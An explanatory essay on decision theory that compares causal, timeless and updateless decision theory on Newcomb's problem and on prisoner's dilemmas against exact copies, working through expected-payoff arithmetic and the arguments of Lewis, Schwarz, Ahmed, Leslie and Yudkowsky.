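# Causal, timeless and updateless decision theory on Newcomb problems with copies and similar agents

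## Newcomb's problem and predictions based on similar agents

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted this choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if it predicted two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as it can get.

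The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, and his 1969 article made it famous. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*, consists largely of Nozick's comments on letters from readers and sets out the two arguments that people have disagreed about ever since.

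The argument for one-boxing compares expected payoffs. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen the agent's choice, so one-boxing will almost certainly yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing only $1,000. The argument for two-boxing appeals to dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that does better whatever the unknown facts are. The opaque box is already full or already empty. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle for Gardner, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or contradictory. Professional philosophers slightly favour two-boxing. The wiki article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

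Causal, timeless and updateless decision theory are rival accounts of how to choose in Newcomb problems. They are hardest to compare when the prediction is based on the agent's similarity to others, such as an exact copy or a group of people who tend to decide as the agent does.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The simplest case of this kind, the prisoner's dilemma, has no predictor. Two players who cannot communicate each either cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of four payoffs. A player does best as the only defector, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst as the only cooperator. Each player therefore gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

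*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) presents the Prisoners' Dilemma with the amounts from Newcomb's problem. Each player can take or decline $1,000 in a transparent box, and declining it gives the other player $1 million. In one variant of this game, the other player is a copy, meaning another instance of the same decision procedure facing the same information.

| | Copy declines the $1,000 | Copy takes the $1,000 |
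|---|---|---|
| **Agent declines the $1,000** | Agent $1,000,000; copy $1,000,000 | Agent $0; copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent takes the $1,000** | Agent $1,001,000; copy $0 | Agent $1,000; copy $1,000 |

Taking the thousand counts as defecting, and declining it counts as cooperating. The agent's four possible payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the predictor's forecast.

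Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. His argument starts from three facts about a prisoner's situation. She can take or leave $1,000. She may also receive $1 million, but nothing she does now affects whether she receives it. She receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his $1,000. Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts and differs only in the third, because there the million depends on a prediction that she will leave her $1,000.

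Lewis then weakened that third condition. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on the outcome of some process that could justify one. One such process is to build a replica of the prisoner, put it in a replica of her predicament and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus, and it might be a poor likeness. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner. The prisoner's third condition is therefore a special case of Newcomb's, and a person's opinion on one puzzle carries over to the other. Lewis thought one should take the thousand in both, however alike the two prisoners are and however sure they are of deciding alike.

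José Luis Bermúdez has disputed the equivalence, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends it against him. The worry is that if a prisoner is certain the other will do as she does, two of the four outcomes are no longer possible, including the one that tempts her to defect. This objection has some force against the case of a perfect copy, but much less against the general claim, because Lewis required only a weak likeness, which leaves all four outcomes possible. The copy version still satisfies Lewis's conditions for a Newcomb problem, whether or not it counts as a dilemma.

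*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a strict form of the copy case, in which the agent can see that its opponent has identical source code and knows that the code will produce the same policy for both of them. But the agent can find out what that policy does only by deciding.

### Four bases for a prediction

Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor makes its prediction. This detail matters a great deal for the theories compared here, so we need to distinguish four methods of prediction.

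The predictor may simulate the agent by running a copy of it. If the agent's decision procedure is deterministic and the simulation is exact, the prediction must be correct, because the same procedure gives the same output for the same input. Such a simulation also cannot tell that it is a simulation, so an agent who knows how the predictor works may wonder whether it is the simulation itself. Some defenders of one-boxing have used this possibility in their arguments.

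The predictor may analyse the procedure instead of running it, as a programmer can read a short program and see what it will print. MacDermott and colleagues point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code, which would allow either method. The two methods are not sharply distinct. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Nate Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron, who cannot foresee what a person will draw but can easily foresee whether they will one-box. In his view, Omicron's reasoning never contained the whole person, but it may well have contained the person's algorithm for this one simple problem. Someone who thinks that any reliable analysis of a complicated agent must carry out steps equivalent to the agent's own will go further and regard the analysis as a simulation.

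A third kind of predictor observes how similar people choose (ten of them, for example) and predicts that the agent will choose as most of them do, without examining the agent's reasoning. The prediction may be quite reliable, although the agent and the others need not reach their choices in the same way.

The predictor may also base its prediction on a trait that inclines the agent toward one choice. Nozick gives an example with this structure but no predictor, and repeats it in Gardner's column. A man does not know whether S or T is his father. S carried a dominant gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them toward scholarly life; T did not carry it. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he becomes a ballplayer because choosing the academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly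 wild", since the man's choice does not affect who his father is. The better-known smoking lesion problem, in which one gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, works the same way.

Nozick concluded that the dominance argument is defeated only if the act influences the state of the world, and that a statistical link between them is not enough. But he warned that a clear case does not settle a hard one merely by resembling it, because whatever makes one clear and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently. An obvious candidate for such a difference is whether making the prediction repeats the agent's deliberation. A simulation repeats the deliberation that produces the choice. When the prediction is based on a gene, the common cause of the prediction and the choice precedes the deliberation, and a predictor who reads the gene learns nothing about how the agent weighs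 the two boxes.

### The box difference

Whatever method the predictor uses, a single number determines which option has the higher expected payoff. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent one-boxes, and *p*₂ the probability that it is full if the agent two-boxes. Then:

Expected payoff of one-boxing = *p*₁ × $1,000,000

Expected payoff of two-boxing = *p*₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000

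Subtracting the second line from the first shows that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff exactly when *p*₁ − *p*₂, the box difference, is greater than 0.001.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *a* whichever choice the agent makes. Then *p*₁ = *a* and *p*₂ = 1 − *a*, so the box difference is 2*a* − 1. This reaches the break-even value of 0.001 when *a* = 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the box difference is 0.98, and the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

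Lewis derived the same threshold in a form that allows the predictor's accuracy to differ between the two choices. He averaged its reliability given that the agent takes the thousand (1 − *p*₂) and given that the agent declines it (*p*₁). This average equals (1 + box difference)/2. Declining has the higher expected value when the average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001. If an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a million, *r* is somewhat larger and the threshold rises a little.

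A predictor's overall success rate can be a poor guide to its box difference. Suppose 99% of a population one-boxes and a predictor fills the box for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, but its box difference is zero because two-boxers are as likely to find the million as one-boxers. An agent who knows this should take both boxes on any of the theories discussed here. Suppose instead that a predictor fills the box for 11% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers. It is wrong about most one-boxers, but its box difference is 0.01, ten times the threshold, and the expected payoffs are $110,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

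These calculations treat *p*₁ and *p*₂ as given. Proponents of each theory interpret the "if" in "if the agent one-boxes" differently, but they all accept the amounts in the boxes and the arithmetic.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads *p*₁ in the most familiar way, as the conditional probability one would assign to a full box on learning that one had taken only that box. Lewis traces this way of computing expected value to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, and it is usually summarized as choosing the act that would be the best news. MacDermott and colleagues observe that applying EDT requires only watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they saw, did and received. The share of full boxes among one-boxers minus the share among two-boxers then estimates the box difference. The predictor's method does not matter, so long as the correlation still holds given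 everything else the agent knows about itself.

Some decision theories depend on the predictor's method as well as its accuracy. Suppose two predictors are each right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. One runs a perfect simulation of the agent and deliberately reverses the result in one case out of ten. The other uses a personality test the agent took as a child. An evidential agent with no further information calculates that one-boxing raises the probability of a full opaque box by 0.8 with either predictor. A causal agent counts only the effects of its choice, so it ordinarily calculates no increase with either predictor and takes the extra $1,000. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* condenses timeless decision theory into choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. By that rule, the increase is large for the simulation, but for the childhood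 test it depends on whether the test captured the same computation. Timeless and evidential decision theory therefore disagree most when the predictor's evidence is least like a copy of the agent.

### Two reference classes

The phrase "agents like this one" can refer to two different groups. The predictor's reference class is the group whose behaviour the predictor uses to forecast the agent's choice. This group depends on the predictor's method, and a good description of the problem specifies who is in it. The agent's reference class is the group that a theory treats as deciding together with the agent, or as people the agent might turn out to be. This group depends on the theory, and perhaps on what the agent believes or cares about, so even complete details of the predictor's records don't determine it.

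The agents a predictor studies can differ from the agents who reason like the one being predicted. A predictor might base its forecast on people of the agent's age and profession, whose reasoning about the boxes has nothing in common with the agent's. There might also be an exact copy of the agent in another city whom the predictor never consulted. When the predictor uses a single exact simulation, the two groups are practically the same, which is one reason the copy case feels much simpler than the group case.

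The agent's class may even depend partly on the agents' own beliefs. *Anthropic decision theory*, a technical report on choice among agents who may be identical, introduces "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how one's own decision relates to those of other agents, and they are true if the agents hold them. The predictor's class, by contrast, does not depend on what the agent thinks about it.

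### The verdict under test

Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy that looks best given its prior, rather than its present observations. One possible verdict on problems with copies and similar agents is that updateless decision theory gives the answer the problem's author intended, causal decision theory does not, and timeless decision theory is too vague to judge.

The intended answer to a problem is the choice its author designed it to favour. For Newcomb's problem that seems to be one-boxing, though the evidence is second-hand. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him, reports that Newcomb would just take the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. This is better evidence of what Newcomb would have done than of what he designed the problem to show. Nozick, who introduced the problem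 to philosophers, argued in the original article that dominance still applies to it. An author's intention therefore cannot also serve as a standard of rationality, since the problem's inventor and its best-known expositor took different sides.

The larger payoff also does not settle what is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a prisoner called Twinky and her clone, who serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. Confessing is the dominant act. Schwarz holds that if the two are rational, they will each serve five years, but would have served only one had they been irrational. "Fails" in the verdict can therefore safely mean only that causal decision theory does not give the intended answer. Lewis would have accepted that description of his view but denied that it was a fault.

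Timeless and updateless decision theory are harder to compare. Timeless decision theory is criticised as vague because it requires an agent to choose for every instance of its computation but does not specify which similar agents count as instances. But updateless decision theory also needs a reference class to be specified. In the LessWrong discussion *decision theory with f ed up reference classes*, one participant who defends the theory grants that it does not specify whose welfare to maximise, so the user has to. The same participant thinks that problems arise only when membership of the class depends on what the agents observe.

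## Causal decision theory holds the prediction fixed

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) does not need to decide which other agents are similar enough to count. Its resemblance to the predictor's simulation, or to people the predictor has studied, may affect how likely it thinks the box is to be full. But it uses the same probability to evaluate both options, so the resemblance gives it no reason to prefer one over the other.

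### One probability for both options

Philosophers have formulated CDT in several ways, and the main versions agree about Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* includes the version that Lewis published in 1981. The agent lists the ways in which the things it cares about might depend causally on what it does now. Lewis called each complete specification of this kind a dependency hypothesis. If *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on are these hypotheses, the expected utility of an act *A* is:

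EU(*A*) = Σᵢ P(*K*ᵢ) × U(*K*ᵢ and *A*)

Here P(*K*ᵢ) is the agent's probability for hypothesis *K*ᵢ, and U(*K*ᵢ and *A*) is the value it places on doing *A* if *K*ᵢ is true. The act appears in the utilities but not in the probabilities. An evidential agent would replace P(*K*ᵢ) with the probability of *K*ᵢ given *A*.

In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter. Either the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever the agent does. Let *q* be the probability that it is full. Then:

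Expected payoff of one-boxing = *q* × $1,000,000

Expected payoff of two-boxing = *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Both *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal to *q*, so the box difference is zero and two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000. The value of *q* makes no difference to this. If *q* is 0.01, the payoffs are $10,000 and $11,000. If it is 0.99, they are $990,000 and $991,000. (The calculation assumes that the agent is sure it is not itself the predictor's simulation.)

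CDT holds the prediction fixed across the options, but the agent's estimate of the prediction can change as it deliberates. An agent who notices that it is about to take both boxes should infer that the predictor probably foresaw this, and should lower *q*. It then uses the lower *q* for both options, and two-boxing is still $1,000 better, so the agent's choice doesn't change. In other problems, this kind of revision can go on forever. In the best-known example, Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, will be waiting in the city he expects the man to choose. The more the man leans towards one city, the better the other looks.

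The formula relies on a particular reading of "if". Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the two readings with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany built nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already believe, we conclude that something must have stopped Hitler from using them, since we know that he didn't. If we ask instead what would have happened had Germany built them, we conclude that he probably would have used them. An evidential agent adds the supposition that it one-boxes to its beliefs and infers that the box is probably full. A causal agent asks what would happen if it one-boxed, leaving the past as it was and changing only the act.

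### The same calculation against a copy

Now suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy, with the payoffs from Lewis's version. Let *q* be the probability that the copy declines its $1,000, which gives the agent $1,000,000. Then:

Expected payoff of declining = *q* × $1,000,000

Expected payoff of taking = *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking the thousand is again better by $1,000 for every *q*. The copy makes the same calculation, so both take the thousand and neither gets the million.

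The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses two prisoners who know they are "psychological twins". If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. The entry concludes that cooperating is a sign of a good outcome but not a cause of one, and that a rational agent should care about what its acts cause.

### When dominance applies

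The dominance argument for two-boxing works only if two-boxing pays more in every state of the payoff table and the states are independent of the acts. The same entry gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. The reasoning is bad because studying makes him more likely to pass.

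*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory to the meaning of "independent". If it means that the act gives no evidence about the state, the contents of the opaque box are not independent of the choice, and a two-boxer makes the student's mistake of applying dominance where it doesn't hold. If it means that the act has no causal influence on the state, the contents are independent and dominance applies. To rely on dominance, two-boxers therefore need a reason to think that causal independence is the kind that matters.

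One such reason is that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to be as rich as possible would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque box was full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing from the friend, and so knows which act is best in light of all the facts. It is odd to follow a theory that recommends a different act.

A second reason is that an evidential agent may pay a large sum to avoid learning something relevant to its choice. Suppose the predictor is 95% accurate and threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An evidential agent that refused would take both boxes whatever it saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this, so the agent expects only $51,000 from refusing. If it pays and then takes only the opaque box, it expects $950,000 − $100,000 = $850,000. It therefore pays, whereas a causal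 agent would not.

Some two-boxers reject the dominance argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and argue for two-boxing from a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. Refuting the dominance principle alone would therefore not refute two-boxing.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

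One-boxers have an obvious retort, which is that they end up with the money. Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face a predictor who is right 99% of the time about each group. The expected results are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 one-boxers** | 99 leave with $1,000,000 | 1 leaves with $0 | $990,000 |
| **100 two-boxers** | 1 leaves with $1,001,000 | 99 leave with $1,000 | $11,000 |

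One-boxers and two-boxers agree about every number in the table but compare different ones. A one-boxer compares the averages, which differ by $979,000. A two-boxer compares people who had the same amount in the opaque box, and in both columns those who took both boxes are $1,000 ahead.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replied on behalf of two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took the $1,000 that was available. In his view, the predictor had reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally. The textbook compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people who fly economy, but not because they fly business class.

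Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently deny the general moral that a good enough predictor can enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that it will fill the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor fills the box for one-boxers, so the box difference is close to 1 and one-boxing is rational. If two-boxing is irrational, the box difference is close to −1, so two-boxing is rational. If the two options are tied, the box difference must be exactly 0.001, but neither choice is then irrational, so the predictor never fills the box and the difference is 0. Each case contradicts itself, so nobody could carry out the policy.

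An evidential agent therefore cannot know in advance that the choice it regards as irrational will earn more money, whereas a causal agent in Newcomb's problem does know this. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which one-boxers can go on thinking that their money shows their choice was rational and two-boxers can go on denying it.

More recent authors have asked what kind of success a theory of rationality should predict. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow describes a two-boxer who comes to endorse a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth one creates in the long run, not how much one has. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gives success more weight as a test but denies that the one-boxers' riches vindicate evidential decision theory, because evidential agents' success in Newcomb problems does not generalise. So even if the money counts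 against CDT, it does not establish which rival to adopt.

### Binding oneself before the prediction

A causal agent who expects to meet the predictor has good reason to become a one-boxer if it can do so before the prediction is made. Suppose the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow and is 99% accurate, and the agent can take a pill today that will make it one-box. Taking the pill changes what the predictor finds, and so affects what goes in the box. The agent expects $990,000 if it takes the pill and $11,000 if it doesn't, since it will then two-box. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the pill.

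Once the predictor has examined the agent, the same pill can only change how many boxes the agent takes. That would cost the agent $1,000, so it should refuse the pill even if it is free. The agent uses one formula both before and after the examination. The same reasoning applies to copying. If an agent commits to cooperating before it is copied, it causes its copy to have the same commitment, but after the copying it can bind only itself.

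The encyclopedia entry describes a way to reconcile the two sides. It may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is itself irrational. These claims are consistent, just as it might be rational to acquire a false belief if someone paid you a million dollars to do so, though the belief would still be false. A causal theorist can admit that an agent who two-boxes failed to prepare properly, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act in the circumstances it now faces.

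Arif Ahmed has argued that two-boxers cannot easily separate single acts from longer plans. If one should never choose an act that one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative, he says, the same should hold for sequences of acts. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post by Schwarz, examines Ahmed's example. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was correct. A bet that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was incorrect wins $75 or loses $25.

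An agent who trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was correct. A causal agent who knows this in advance and expects to one-box should therefore one-box, for a total of $125, because two-boxing would make it lose the bet. But it would have been $50 better off, whatever the prediction was, if it had two-boxed and bet *against* the predictor, so it has knowingly carried out a plan that is worse than another.

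Schwarz accepts this but denies that it is a fault, because the agent choosing its boxes has no direct control over how it will bet later and should treat its later act like another person's. Similarly, two prisoners who both defect would have done better had they both cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. This reply is consistent, but it shows that the causal standard is narrow, applying only to what the agent can bring about in the present moment.

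### Deterministic twins

The copy case challenges this standard most when the two agents are exactly alike. Suppose a deterministic AI program wants money only for itself. Someone makes an exact copy of it, places the two too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time, and gives them the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000.

Unless a computer malfunctions, the agent and its copy will do the same thing. If each room has a whiteboard, any words the agent writes on its board will also appear on the copy's. Even if someone offered the agent $10 million to make the boards differ, it could not do so. The two outcomes in the payoff table in which the agent and its copy act differently are therefore impossible. The agent will get $1,000,000 if it sends the money and $1,000 if it doesn't.

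A causal agent who thinks there is a 1% chance that the copy will send the money values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000. Opponents of CDT object that the agent should expect to receive neither amount, and that it makes no sense to choose by these figures. Their objection does not depend on a predictor who favours irrational people, since the case has no predictor, or on binding oneself in advance, since the reasoning is the same before and after the copying.

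The defender can answer that the agent has no power over the copy's choice because that choice was already determined. But the agent's own choice was determined too, and compatibilists hold that an agent can choose freely even in a deterministic world. If the agent chooses to send the money, then its program was always going to produce that result in both rooms. The opponent concludes that although the agent does not cause the copy's choice, it settles that choice in every sense that matters in practice.

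Causal theorists reject that last step. In the parallel case of a predictor who is certain to be right, the encyclopedia entry maintains that an agent who one-boxes would still have done better by taking both boxes. On the causal reading of "would", we imagine a small change to what actually happens where the agent is and leave everything elsewhere unchanged, so the twins no longer act alike. The dispute is about whether this imagined situation should guide an agent who knows it will not occur.

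Ahmed gives a smaller example with the same structure in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better in either case. But P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Suzie cannot affect the past, so a causal agent takes Bet 1, which it is certain to lose. Ahmed regards this as a refutation of causal decision theory.

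These cases are persuasive partly because the match is exact and holds whatever the agent does, for whatever reason, even on a whim. If copying introduced errors, or if a light showed one twin that the other had already chosen, the twins might still usually make the same choice, but we would need evidence that they did.

### What it means for CDT to fail

CDT fails on these problems in the sense that agents who follow it reliably end up with less money than agents who one-box or cooperate. CDT agents can foresee this. Lewis wrote of himself and his fellow two-boxers, "We knew what to expect." They accept that they get less money but deny that this shows any irrationality.

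Schwarz defends this position in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes the 2017 successor to timeless decision theory. He grants that selfish agents who follow the newer theory often do better on average across a population. But he thinks the more appropriate question is how well agents do in a given decision problem, however they came to face it. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Taking both boxes then yields $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than taking only the box with the million. Schwarz admits that he cannot prove his test is better.

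He also distinguishes what an agent should do from what kind of agent an engineer should build. An engineer who wants an agent to earn as much as possible over its lifetime should consider which problems the agent's dispositions will lead it into. The best design depends on the environment, since someone might reward causal agents and punish others. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent who cares about other people. In the copy dilemma, an agent who values the copy's money as much as its own compares combined payoffs. Declining yields $2,000,000 rather than $1,001,000 if the copy declines, and $1,001,000 rather than $2,000 if the copy takes. Declining is therefore the dominant act for this agent, so it will decline even though it reasons causally.

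This changes what the agent wants, so it does not answer the objection about twins who want money only for themselves. Schwarz acknowledges that it does not help in Newcomb's problem either, but replies that such situations practically never arise. Lewis did not think two-boxers could set the puzzle aside on those grounds, because its equivalent, the prisoner's dilemma, is "deplorably common in real life".

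## Timeless decision theory chooses for every instance of a shared computation

Causal decision theorists and their opponents agree that a deterministic agent does not cause its twin's choice, but they disagree about whether the agent may still treat that choice as depending on its own. Timeless decision theory (TDT) allows this because a single computation produces both choices. Earlier writers had defended cooperation between similar agents, but without a general method for working out what depends on what.

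### Superrationality and exact doubles

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a standard he called superrationality. A superrational player in a symmetric game assumes that the other players are equally rational and that the problem has one right answer, which they will all find. The player therefore considers only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's amounts, these are joint cooperation and joint defection. Joint cooperation pays more, so the superrational player declines the $1,000.

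Superrational reasoning works only if the other players reason the same way, because anyone who takes the thousand against a superrational opponent gets $1,001,000. It also applies only to games in which everyone faces the same choice, so it does not cover games against Newcomb's predictor.

John Leslie reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991). A traveller crossing a plain comes to what looks like a mirror, pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, and the traveller is touching an exact mirror-image double. If the traveller throws a stone and kills a bird, the double kills a bird too.

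Leslie thinks the traveller can make certain that a second bird dies by throwing a stone at the first. He calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and he thinks it is more than having evidence about the double, because a true double could not fail to throw. He does not claim that the traveller throws both stones. If a snake creeps up on each of them, each runs because of his own fear. The double also quasi-causes the traveller's throw, and quasi-causation can run backwards in time. Suppose a predictor has a computer replica of the agent that runs faster than the agent. By taking both boxes, the agent quasi-causes the replica to have taken both already, and the replica's choice then causes the predictor, in the ordinary way, to leave the opaque box empty.

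Leslie challenges the dominance argument with a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is an actor who watches the agent and tries to copy every movement, with occasional mistakes. In the table of four outcomes, confessing is still better for the agent whatever the actor does, but it would be foolish because the actor would probably confess too. A causal theorist can accept all of this, because the agent causes the actor's move and dominance therefore doesn't apply. Leslie must also claim that a guarantee of matching moves is just as good when no causal link provides it. He supports this claim mostly by appealing to intuition. He asks whether, after watching a replica match every wave of your arms for hours, you would really press the button that gives you the smaller reward if the replica presses it too.

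Leslie extends the argument to imperfect replicas. He sees no significant difference between a computer that errs 8% of the time because its electricity supply is irregular and one that errs just as often because its model of the agent is crude. The two cases may differ under TDT, because a crude model may not run the agent's computation at all.

### Two calculators and one product

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) includes this kind of dependence in a causal graph. Such a graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects, and it also shows which variables carry information about which others. Two variables that share a cause are usually correlated even if neither affects the other, but once we know everything about the shared cause, learning one gives us no further information about the other.

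For example, someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. In each place, a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelopes must be at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. But if we know the number in the envelopes, we can't learn anything about the total on Neptune from the total in Mongolia.

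Calculators behave differently. Suppose one in Mongolia and one on Neptune are each ready to multiply 678 by 987. An inspector has examined both, transistor by transistor, but has not worked out the product. A reliable source says that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and the inspector gives each a probability of one half. On an ordinary causal graph, the two displays are then independent, because the inspector knows the complete physical state of both machines. The probability that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second would be ½ × ½ = ¼, and a bet that pays $100 on that result would be worth $25. In fact the bet is worth less than ten cents, because the two calculators will almost certainly show the same number.

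The ordinary graph leaves out the inspector's uncertainty about arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each display. We cannot observe this node directly, but we can infer its value from one display and so predict what the other will show. The same structure allows for malfunctions. In an example from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, three calculators work on the same problem. Two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086. We would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator has made an error, much as we would combine three noisy measurements of one quantity.

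Yudkowsky uses the arrows to claim only that our uncertainty about an answer behaves like uncertainty about a cause, not that numbers exert forces on machines. An agent who knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would already know the product and would not need the extra node.

He also distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output varies with its inputs. Multiplying 678 by 987 is a computation with its inputs already specified, so every machine that carries it out correctly gets the same output.

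### The procedure

Yudkowsky's next step is to have the agent represent its own decision as the output of a computation. A causal agent evaluates an act by a kind of surgery on its graph. It cuts the arrows that lead into the act, sets the act to one of the options and traces the effects. A timeless agent performs the same surgery on the node for the computation that produces the act:

1. Build a graph of the situation that includes the relevant physical causes and a node for each relevant computation whose output is unknown.
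2. Find the node for the computation that the agent is now carrying out. Take the known facts about the agent's starting state as given, so that whatever put it in that state provides no further information.
3. Set the output of that node to one of the options, and leave alone everything that does not depend on it.
4. Follow the arrows. Every faithful instance of the computation, whether in the agent, a copy or a simulation, now gives this output, and anything that depends on one of those instances changes to match.
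5. Calculate the expected utility of the result, do the same for each other option, and choose the best.

*Ingredients* also gives the rule as a formula. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the option *A* that maximises:

Σ P(*O* if this computation outputs *A*) × U(*O*)

The sum is over the possible outcomes *O*, and U(*O*) is the value the agent places on each. The "if" refers to the surgery in steps 3 and 4, not to learning that the computation's output is *A*.

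The formula refers to the computation that evaluates it. The agent can evaluate the formula without already knowing the output, because its graph needs a node for the output but not the output's value. The 2010 paper gives no fuller algorithm. Yudkowsky postponed the formal presentation to justify some extra steps first, and the paper ends without giving it. Those steps are related to Richard Jeffrey's proposal that a choice should still look best to an agent who knows it has made it.

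### Newcomb's problem with an exact simulation

Yudkowsky applies his graphs to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent, Andy, is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Andy arrives at 7 a.m. The experimenters copy him and his surroundings, run the copy, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the copy one-boxes. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. Both Andys hear the same recording, which states that the experimenters have already filled the box or left it empty. The graph has two branches:

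Andy's computation → simulated Andy's choice → opaque box → payoff

Andy's computation → Andy's choice at 8 a.m. → payoff

If we set the output of the computation to one-boxing, the simulated Andy one-boxes and the box is full, so *p*₁ = 1. If we set it to two-boxing, the simulated Andy two-boxes and the box is empty, so *p*₂ = 0. The box difference is 1, and Andy compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. He leaves out the other two payoffs, $1,001,000 and nothing, because they would require one computation to give two different outputs.

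Andy need not be sure how the predictor works. Suppose he thinks there is a probability *g* that it ran his computation, and that otherwise it used some unrelated method that fills the box with probability *r*. Then:

*p*₁ = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

*p*₂ = (1 − *g*) × *r*

The box difference is *g*, so Andy should one-box if he thinks the probability that the predictor simulated him is greater than one in a thousand.

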